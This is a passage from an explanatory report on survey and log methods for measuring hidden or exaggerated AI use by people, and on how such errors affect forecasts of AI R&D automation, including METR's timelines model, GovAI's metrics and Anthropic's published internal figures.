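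The conditions that Blair and colleagues give for sensitivity bias are a better guide to a new setting than their averages. They argue that the bias arises only when a respondent has someone in mind who might judge the answer, thinks this person could infer it, thinks the person prefers a particular answer, and expects some harm from giving a different one. A reviewer under ICML's ban who doubts that the survey is anonymous meets all four conditions. A programmer whose manager praises AI use may meet them too, but there the preferred answer is to report using AI. Exaggeration averaged 12 points, so a survey at such a firm could be less accurate than one at a firm with a ban, although almost a third of the studies behind that average concern support for authoritarian regimes.

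Researchers can ask staff about these four beliefs and should expect their answers to differ. In the *Supplementary Materials for When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*, Blair and colleagues show that respondents to a large African survey disagreed widely about who had sent the interviewer, and that the share who named their government varied greatly by country.

The few list experiments on AI use fit this account. The gaps were 13 and 14 points for students' cheating, which universities punish, and 3 points for online workers' AI "help". The student gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated, because studies of about 1,000 people tend to find a significant difference only when chance has enlarged it. For planning, a reasonable guess for the bias is 3 to 5 points where AI use breaks no rule, and 10 to 25 points where someone could lose a job or a publication over it.

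### Direct and list answers in one estimate

A study doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of question. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2013), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, put both to everyone. They accept every direct admission as true and use the list only to find hidden users among the people who said "no":

estimate = share who admit use + share who deny it × (average long-list count among deniers − average short-list count among deniers)

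In the example with 2,000 professionals, 36% admit using AI and 64% deny it. If the deniers' average is 0.375 higher on the long list than on the short list, the estimate is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.375, or 60%. The standard error is 3.6 points instead of 4.5, because the noisy list estimate is now needed only for the deniers. In a trial with about 1,000 online workers, the method cut the variance by 14% to 67%, with the largest cuts for behaviors that many people admitted.

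The formula assumes that nobody falsely claims to use AI, so it would overstate AI use at a company whose staff exaggerate. Researchers can partly check this assumption by looking at people who admit using AI. Among them, those given the long list should report, on average, exactly one more item than those given the short list. An average difference of 0.7 would mean that some of them were exaggerating, miscounting, or hiding their use on the list.

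The order of the questions also affects the answers. When the list came first in the trial, people whose list included CNN were 13 percentage points more likely to say afterwards that they watched CNN. When the direct question came first, two of the five lists failed the check on admitters. Aronow and colleagues therefore recommend randomizing the order. But in Rosenfeld and colleagues' pretest, more people refused to answer the indirect questions after a direct one, so a pilot should test for that. Where an admission could put someone in danger, researchers should leave out the direct question.

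### People whose AI use is known

Researchers can also measure a survey's error by including people whose AI use is already on record. Suppose logs show that 400 professionals used AI last month, but only 240 of them, or 60%, admit it when asked directly. If other users are equally candid and non-users answer truthfully, the 36% in the main survey becomes 0.36/0.60, or 60%. The standard error of this corrected estimate is about 3 points, smaller than the list experiment's.

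But if half of all users rely on banned tools and only 40% of those admit using AI, then 50% of users admit it overall and the true rate of use is 72%. Known non-users are harder to find, but staff who were on leave all month can't have used AI at work, so the share of them who report using it gives the rate of false admissions.

People report AI use fairly accurately when they have little reason to hide it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen students access to ChatGPT and compared their account records with their own reports. Access raised the self-reported share using generative AI by 61 percentage points, slightly less than the increase in the records. This is weak evidence of how candid people would be under a ban. The comparison also requires permission to link each person's answers to their records.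 *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (2025), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers with donated ChatGPT histories without linking individuals, which protects the donors but can't show who misreported.

Known totals can also make estimates more precise. Blair and colleagues cite a study that used official vote counts to cut the variance of a list experiment by 88%. A hospital's logs could provide a similar total for any group of staff whose AI use they record completely.

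### A separate error for each source

The standard way to combine estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which works only if none is biased. In the running example, the direct question gives 36% with a standard error of 1.1 points, and the list gives 60% with a standard error of 4.5 points. The direct question would get about 95% of the weight, and the combined estimate would be 37%, which mostly reflects the users' denials.

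Researchers can correct for this by adding a second error term, for bias, to the direct question's estimate. If a researcher thinks bias could easily put that estimate off by 15 points, its total uncertainty is √(1.1² + 15²), or about 15 points. The list estimate then gets 92% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 58%.

With more sources, it helps to write down how each could be wrong. The formula that corrects a detector's flagged share works for any source that counts users. The share of users the source correctly counts replaces recall, and the share of non-users it wrongly counts replaces the false positive rate.

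Suppose a hospital wants to know how many clinicians used AI to write at least one letter in March. Leaving chance aside, its three sources might imply these ranges:

| Source | Observed share | Users it catches | Non-users it wrongly counts | Implied true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 36% | 50–80% | 0% | 45–72% |
| Logs of the approved tool | 30% | 50–75% | 0% | 40–60% |
| Detector run on the letters | 42% | 70–90% | 0–5% | 44–60% |

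All three fit a true share between 45% and 60%. A statistician would replace the ranges with probability distributions and calculate which true shares fit the data best. If the ranges had not overlapped, at least one assumption would have to be wrong.

Overlap between estimates is weaker evidence when their sources share a fault. Clinicians who lie on the survey may also avoid the approved tool and rewrite AI text thoroughly. All three estimates would then be too low, even if they agreed.

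### Estimates that should stay apart

Estimates that answer different questions can't be combined by weighting them. Surveys of AI use in the same setting differ by up to 40 points, according to *Underreporting of AI use*, and some of that difference comes from what they count. Even correct figures from one study can be far apart. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, the study of Prolific workers, reports a list estimate of 14.2% for all workers and a figure of 68.4% from weekly ChatGPT users' histories, but AI help in only 7,100 of those users' 712,930 submissions, or 1%.

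Averaging 14.2%, 68.4% and 1% gives 28%, which does not measure anything. The second and third figures can both be right, because the workers who had used ChatGPT did so for an average of about 25 submissions each, out of roughly 1,750. The average of 25 is itself misleading, since 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A platform needs the 1% figure to decide whether to trust its data, and the share of assisted submissions that came from heavy users to decide whether to monitor them.

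Researchers can convert one quantity into another if they measure the link between them. If users and non-users submit equally often, the share of submissions with AI help equals the share of workers who use AI multiplied by the share of their submissions on which they use it. Multiplying the 68.4% of workers by about 1.5% of their submissions gives the 1% of all submissions. Without the 1.5%, researchers can infer almost nothing about the share of submissions from the share of workers.

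### A study plan for one hospital

The plan below suits a hospital that can invite 2,000 clinicians and expects 1,000 to reply. A laboratory could follow the same steps with its scientists and engineers.

1. Write down the estimand, including the tools, the month and the disclosure rule. Then give three colleagues ten imagined cases and ask which ones count. If they disagree on more than one or two, respondents will too.

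2. Have an outside body collect the answers, and get a written promise that nobody will face discipline because of them. A manager who asks for results from a team of 12 has not understood the promise.

3. Interview about 20 clinicians on who they think will read their answers and what could happen to them. If hardly anyone expects a cost, use an anonymous direct question and spend the savings on a better response rate. If they believe the hospital can trace every form, fix that first, because a coin or a friend's birthday won't reassure them.

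4. Choose the sample split before seeing any data. With 300 people answering a direct question and 700 a crosswise question with an anchor, the gap between the two has a standard error of about 5 points. The hospital could not tell a gap smaller than 10 points from chance. If its decision depends on comparing departments, the study is too small.

5. Pilot the questions on 50 people who will not take part later. Rewrite them if many fail the practice case, or if people who explain their answers aloud turn out to be counting spelling checkers.

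6. Run the survey for two weeks, directly after the month it covers. Be suspicious if departments with strict rules reply much less than others, if the anchor suggests that fewer than 80% were paying attention, or if the crosswise estimate is below the direct one by more than chance allows.

7. Collect the logs for the same month, as totals. These are a minimum. At an American national laboratory, fewer than 10% of employees used the in-house AI tool each month, but more reported trying outside tools such as ChatGPT, according to *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025). Logs that show more users than the survey does are a sign of under-reporting, or of software that opens the tool automatically.

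8. Calibrate the survey on 400 people with logged use. If many of them deny it, report the main result with and without the correction.

9. If the estimand concerns documents, run a detector or word count on letters from before ChatGPT as well as new ones, after removing templates and copied passages. A method that finds AI in more than 1% or 2% of the old letters isn't ready for the new ones.

10. Publish every estimate with its own estimand, and a combined range only for those that share one. Recalculate the range with each assumption at its least favourable value. If the hospital would act differently at the two ends, it should pay for a better measurement of whichever assumption moves the range most, which will usually be how many users the method misses.

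## Using the estimates to forecast the automation of AI research

AI research automation means AI doing work in AI research and development (R&D) that people used to do. The leading AI companies are openly pursuing it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Anyone forecasting when this will happen needs to know what share of the research AI already does, how much faster or more valuable it makes people's work (the uplift), and how quickly both are changing. Misreported AI use can distort all of these figures.

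### From a share of the work to a speed

Suppose AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole job then takes (1 − f) + f/s of the time it used to take, so

overall speed = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Suppose AI triples speed on 60% of a laboratory's work, but staff report using it on only 40%. Under Amdahl's law, which relates overall speedup to the share of work accelerated, the laboratory's speed has risen by 67%, but the staff reports would imply a rise of only 36%.

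| Share of work AI speeds up | Overall speed if AI triples it | Overall speed if AI does it almost instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 10 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 20 |
| 97% | 2.8 | 33 |

A two-point error in AI's measured share of the work hardly affects the last column at 25%, but at 95% it changes the figure from 20 to 33. When AI does nearly all the work, forecasters should measure what people still do. Chan and colleagues warn that one task that only humans can do may hold back an otherwise automated process. Automating that task could greatly speed up research while barely changing AI's measured share.

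The share in the formula refers to the time the work would have taken without AI, but surveys more naturally ask how people spend their time now. If AI-assisted tasks fill 40% of today's hours at triple speed, a day's output would have taken 1.8 days without AI (0.6 + 3 × 0.4), so the overall speedup is 1.8 times. Using 40% as the share in the formula would understate the speedup as 1.36 times.

### A forecasting model with eight parameters

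METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets out a forecast by Kwa, one of its researchers. Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the work so quickly that only the human part takes time, so the uplift is 1/(1 − f). The share itself follows an S-shaped curve:

ln[f / (1 − f)] = v × [ln(effective compute) − ln(effective compute at which AI can do half the work)]

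Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. The parameter v determines how much automation increases as AI improves. Moving from 50% to 73% automation requires an e^(1/v)-fold increase in effective compute.

Kwa put f at 25% to 50% in January 2026, which implies an uplift of 1.33 to 2, and put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. The inputs are "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and asking around. The median forecast is 99% automation in 2032.

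A rough version of the calculation gives a date of late 2031. In Kwa's model, computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year and software efficiency by a factor of five, so effective compute grows by a factor of 13. With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of its range, the left side of the equation rises by 0.9 a year. Getting from 37.5% to 99% takes a rise of 5.1, or about 5.7 years. In the full model, automation also speeds up software progress, and the growth of computing power can slow down.

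| Starting share in January 2026 | 1/v | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.85 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 2.85 | 5.1 |
| 37.5% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 37.5% | 4.2 | 8.4 |

Doubling the starting share from 25% to 50% brings the date forward by little more than a year, while varying v across its range moves the date by more than five years. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, v and the rate at which software improvements get harder to find mattered most, and the other parameters had modest effects. Forecasters therefore gain more from tracking how the share changes than from measuring it precisely in a single year. Kwa suggests estimating v from repeated studies of uplift, or by listing what companies automate each year.

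### When candour changes along with use

Suppose AI's true share of the work at a laboratory grows from 40% to 60% in a year, and staff disclose 25% of that use at the start of the year and 50% at the end. Reported use triples, from 10% (0.40 × 0.25) to 30% (0.60 × 0.50), although true use has grown by only half.

The table shows what happens if a forecaster fits Kwa's curve to two yearly surveys and extends it at the same rate.

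| Share of AI use disclosed, year 1 and year 2 | Reported use | Forecast wait for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 40%, 60% | 5.2 years |
| 25%, 50% | 10%, 30% | 4.0 years |
| 25%, 25% | 10%, 15% | 13.7 years |
| 50%, 33% | 20%, 20% | Forever |

In the second row, both surveys understate AI use, yet the forecast is more than a year too early because they overstate its growth. The third row shows that a constant bias doesn't necessarily cancel out. Reported use grows by the right factor, 1.5, but staff who disclose a quarter of their AI use can never report more than 25%, so the reported curve is much flatter than the true one.

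A laboratory that repeats its survey should measure each time how candidly staff report their AI use, for example by comparing the answers of some staff with their tool logs. It should then correct each year's figure using that year's measurement.

### The GovAI metrics

Chan and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, propose 14 metrics for following AI research automation and its effects on safety and oversight. Some come from experiments and some from staff surveys. Others come from records of daily work, or from data on staffing, spending and what AI systems have permission to do. These six bear most directly on how much of the research AI does:

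| Metric | What a company would record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff views | AI use and time saved, by type of task | Novelty inflates the gains, and staff stop counting tasks that AI has taken over |
| High-stakes decisions | Whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made the recommendation | Staff may understate AI's part to protect their reputation |
| Time allocation | Activities on researchers' screens, sorted by software | Misses thinking away from the screen |
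| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers | Can rise if AI makes each researcher more valuable |
| Compute by activity | Computing power that in-house AI agents use | Falls if models become cheaper to run |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of R&D spending | Rises with chip prices or bigger training runs |

The capital share, for example, can easily mislead. A company that spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. A 25% rise in chip prices would lift it to 83% with no change in what AI does.

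For high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or releasing a model, Chan and colleagues suggest adding survey questions to the company's approval process. This makes the data easy to collect, but respondents are named and their superiors will read the answers, much like the declarations that journals collect from authors. A manager who adopted an AI's recommendation almost unchanged may describe it as "analysis". An anonymous survey afterwards would probably get franker answers, though it couldn't link them to particular decisions.

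Measuring how researchers spend their time depends less on their candour. If they spend fewer hours writing code and more hours reviewing what AI wrote, that is strong evidence of automation, whatever they report. However, researchers may object to software that monitors their screens, and the company would hold the data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention, and suggest that outside organisations run the surveys. They also note that many of the metrics detect automation only after it has happened.

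### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Even people with nothing to hide can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points, so they must have believed it had cut their time by roughly a fifth.

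Indirect questions would not have corrected that error, because the developers were reporting what they believed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and the design began to fail. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to "AI disallowed". Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

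A made-up example shows how much the missing tasks can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on seven of them and eight hours on the other three. The true saving is 31 hours out of 100, or 31%. If the developer withholds the three tasks where AI helps most, the saving measured in the trial is 7 hours out of 70, or 10%.

In the raw results, AI reduced task time by 18% among the returning developers and 4% among the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. The slowdown of early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to today's tools, but the 40-point misjudgement is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

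### Secret AI use in a control group

Developers who dread working without AI may also use it when a trial forbids it. METR does not list this problem, but it could affect any trial that compares people with and without AI, including the comparisons that Chan and colleagues recommend.

Suppose 80% of researchers solve a task with AI and 50% solve it without, so the true effect is 30 points. If 20% of the no-AI group secretly use AI and benefit as much as anyone else, that group's success rate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80%, or 56%. The effect appears to be 24 points. In general,

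apparent effect = true effect × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the no-AI group)

Dividing 24 by 0.8 recovers the 30 points. If the experimenters believed that only 10% had cheated, they would get 26.7.

The correction is less reliable if the people who cheat are those who would gain the most from AI. Suppose AI would raise the success rate by 50 points for them and by 25 for everyone else, so the average is still 30. The measured effect would then be 20 points. Dividing by 0.8 would give 25, which is the effect on people who obeyed the rule and leaves out the cheaters' larger gains.

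Experimenters also need to know how many participants cheated. With 57 participants, a crosswise estimate of 20% would have a confidence interval from below zero to about 45%, which is too imprecise to be useful. Recording screens, or supplying computers that can't access AI tools, would work better.

### What 349 technical workers reported

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers about their gains from AI. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful the person's work has become to them, their team or their leaders. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains a lot of speed, but little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

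The median respondent reported that AI had made them three times as fast. Median answers to three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR asked one of these questions for several dates, and respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

In Kwa's model, the automated share is f = 1 − 1/uplift, so the value gains of 1.4 and 2 correspond to 29% and 50%, almost exactly the range Kwa had guessed. The speed gain of 3 corresponds to 67%. In the rough calculation above, starting from the speed figure instead of the value figures would make 99% automation arrive nine months to nearly two years earlier. The value figures are better for forecasting because extra work that nobody needed does not bring the next AI model closer.

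Even these estimates may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 40-point error, reported the smallest gains of any group, though their work may give them fewer uses for AI. Seven people gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could see public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so keen users of AI may be overrepresented.

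METR advises AI companies to define more carefully the quantity they ask about, to use enough respondents, and to survey preferably managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

### Anthropic's figures on its own research

Anthropic has published more data than most companies on how much of its work Claude models do. The first three figures below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The fourth comes from a set of measures that Anthropic released in September, which Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

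| Figure | Date | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | May 2026 | Software traced the lines added to the company's production code |
| Engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | April–June 2026 | Lines of code per engineer |
| Research staff produced 4 times as much | March 2026 | Median answer in a poll of 130 employees |
| Claude led 26% of AI R&D work | August 2026 | Claude models graded a sample of tasks |

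The 80% figure is probably a fair estimate of the share of lines. Anthropic points out that its tracing has gaps and that some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Its leaders had publicly said 90% or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. The share of lines is still very different from the share of work. Putting 80% into Kwa's formula would give an uplift of 5, which would be right only if research consisted of typing code and every line had taken equally long to write before AI.

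People outside the company disagree about what such figures imply. One guess, from a post discussed on Redwood Research's blog, is that having AI write 90% of the code makes engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets them produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. According to METR's *Notes*, Kwa argued in July that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity, though Kwa adds that others at METR disagree. The answer depends on the value of the extra code. Eight times as much code doubles output if output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, but raises it by only 23% if output grows with the tenth root.

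Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and expects that the true gain was "somewhat lower" than the poll's fourfold figure. In May, METR (2026) was harsher about an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which it thought provided little evidence about risk because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

The 26% comes from a more elaborate method. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated AI's role from no involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task when it can do most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.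 The share at this level was below 1% in February. No task reached full autonomy, but AI at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work.

Those percentages come from the same dataset, but Kwa's formula would give an uplift of 1.35 for 26% and 10 for 90%. The choice of threshold matters far more here than sampling error. A threshold can also exaggerate a trend, since many tasks may have been just below "leads" in February and needed only a small improvement to reach it. A Claude model grading Claude's contribution could make the same mistake on thousands of tasks, and a larger sample would not fix that. A useful check would be to have people grade a few hundred tasks without seeing Claude's grades.

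A gain in researchers' output also does not translate directly into faster AI progress, because experiments need computing power as well as people. In Kwa's model, research output grows with labour raised to a power between about 0.1 and 0.35, so four times the labour with the same computing power yields only 1.1 to 1.6 times the research. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic as estimating that doubling overall progress would take a productivity uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic observed. Redwood Research guesses that it would take an uplift of about 5 times if the gain came from each person working faster, which is worth more than adding the same amount of labour as extra people.

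### Who might exaggerate

Staff at an AI company have reasons to overstate their AI use. They build the product, many of them own shares in the company, and their leaders have told the public that AI writes nearly all the code. An engineer who still writes most of it by hand may feel old-fashioned saying so. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, but admiration from colleagues can have the same effect as a reward. Staff may also remember the time AI saved them better than the time they spent fixing its mistakes.

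Researchers may understate AI's role outside coding. A senior researcher is paid for judgement, so they have more to lose by admitting that an AI chose the next experiment than by admitting that it wrote the code. The same survey could overstate AI's share of coding and understate its share of decisions. In that case, a forecaster who adjusted both estimates in the same direction would make one of them less accurate.

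The company's incentives can differ from its employees'. Anthropic's safety policy treats AI that compresses two years of progress into one as a threshold, so a figure just under 2 has different consequences from one just over. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a public document in August stating that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR used numbers in that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

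This doesn't show that Anthropic distorted its estimate. Its public statement matched its central figure, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the judgment was.

### What papers can and can't add

By the end of 2025, LLMs had edited or written some of the text in most biomedical papers, according to estimates from word frequencies. These estimates are weak evidence of how much research AI has automated. If writing takes up a tenth of research time, and AI triples the speed of writing for 89% of papers, research as a whole becomes only 6% faster. The estimates would also miss an AI agent that designed and ran every experiment in a paper if the author wrote the text alone. They exclude much of AI companies' most important work because it is unpublished. Once nearly every paper contains LLM text, the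 figure can barely rise further, even if AI does more of the research.

Papers are more useful for showing when a tool spread. Many exist from before and after each new model, so they can show which fields took up AI writing first, and those fields may have been early to use AI for other tasks. Papers can also help to track how openly authors disclose AI use. If the share of papers with signs of LLM text stays level while declarations double, authors have become more open, and forecasters should be wary of surveys from the same period that show rapid growth.

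Counting results is more directly useful for forecasting. METR's *Notes* list an August 2026 study by Cunningham and Rush that used public records to look for an acceleration in discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. This method doesn't depend on anyone disclosing their AI use, although a burst of discoveries can have causes other than AI.

### An indirect survey inside a laboratory

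Asking laboratory staff whether they use AI would be pointless, because nearly all of them do. An indirect question is better spent on reliance that people would rather not admit. An outside organisation could put a crosswise question to research staff in the same form as the one for clinicians, with a friend's birthday as statement B and this as statement A:

> In the past 30 days, I approved AI-written research code or an AI-written analysis that I had not read, and I did not tell anyone.

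If the laboratory suspects that staff exaggerate their AI use, statement A could instead be "In the past 30 days, I wrote most of my code without AI", because staff there would be embarrassed to admit that they used AI less than colleagues assume.

The main difficulty is that laboratories are small. Asking everyone would normally solve this, since a direct question to the entire staff has no sampling error. A crosswise question still has the noise from the birthdays. These are the standard errors if 30% of staff have done what statement A describes and everyone follows the instructions:

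| People who answer | Random sample of a large staff | Entire staff |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 points | 16 points |
| 130 | 8.6 points | 7.6 points |
| 400 | 4.9 points | 4.3 points |
| 2,000 | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |

With 130 people, the number in Anthropic's poll, the 95% interval would be about 15 points either way, even if those people were the whole research staff. Two such surveys a year apart could not reliably detect a rise from 30% to 45%, the kind of change a forecaster wants to measure.

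Pooling results across laboratories is the best remedy. Five laboratories with 400 respondents each would give an interval of about 4 points either way for the group as a whole, and Chan and colleagues already suggest industry-wide totals for sensitive data. However, pooled results would not show which laboratory has the problem. Another option is a rarer birthday range. With "born between 1 January and 5 February", which is true of about one person in ten, the standard error for an entire staff of 130 falls from 7.6 points to 3.3. But people who did what statement A describes would then be nine times as likely as others to say "exactly one", so staff would depend much more on the outside organisation to keep names off the answers.

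Protected questions don't work for high-stakes decisions, because perhaps only a dozen people take part in them. An auditor would do better to interview those people and read the documents they had in front of them.

### Would logs make the survey unnecessary?

Staff at AI laboratories mostly use their employer's own models through company accounts, so their logs should miss much less AI use than those of a hospital, where clinicians can use ChatGPT on their phones. The logs cover everyone every day and don't depend on memory or honesty. METR's *Notes* describe Deng's attempt to use 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code to put an upper limit on productivity gains. Compute data are even more informative. If in-house agents use a growing share of a company's computing power relative to its customers, AI is probably doing more of the research, even if survey answers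 suggest otherwise.

This argument is right about measuring how much staff use AI, and a laboratory with good logs should not spend money on a survey to find out. But logs are weaker evidence of reliance. They may show that Claude wrote 600 lines and that an engineer approved them four minutes later, but not whether the engineer understood the change or had given up reading. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, which tempts people to approve code unread. Neither logs nor compute data show what staff would have done without AI. One commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to "fraction of work done by AIs" as a measure for this reason, since having AI changes what work a company takes on.

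The other problem is limited access to evidence. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from the inside. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they combined benchmark results, compute and staffing data with employee surveys and about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

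A survey total is easier to publish. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys of AI use as low in commercial sensitivity and compute data as high. A laboratory could agree in advance to let the outside organisation publish the percentage, whatever it is, because a finding that 30% of staff approved code without reading it would embarrass the company but would not help its rivals train models.

A survey would not have settled METR's main question, though. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the growth in benchmark scores as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration was even more uncertain. Better answers from staff about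 which parts of the work they had really handed over could improve that guess a little, but the largest uncertainty is in how to measure progress.
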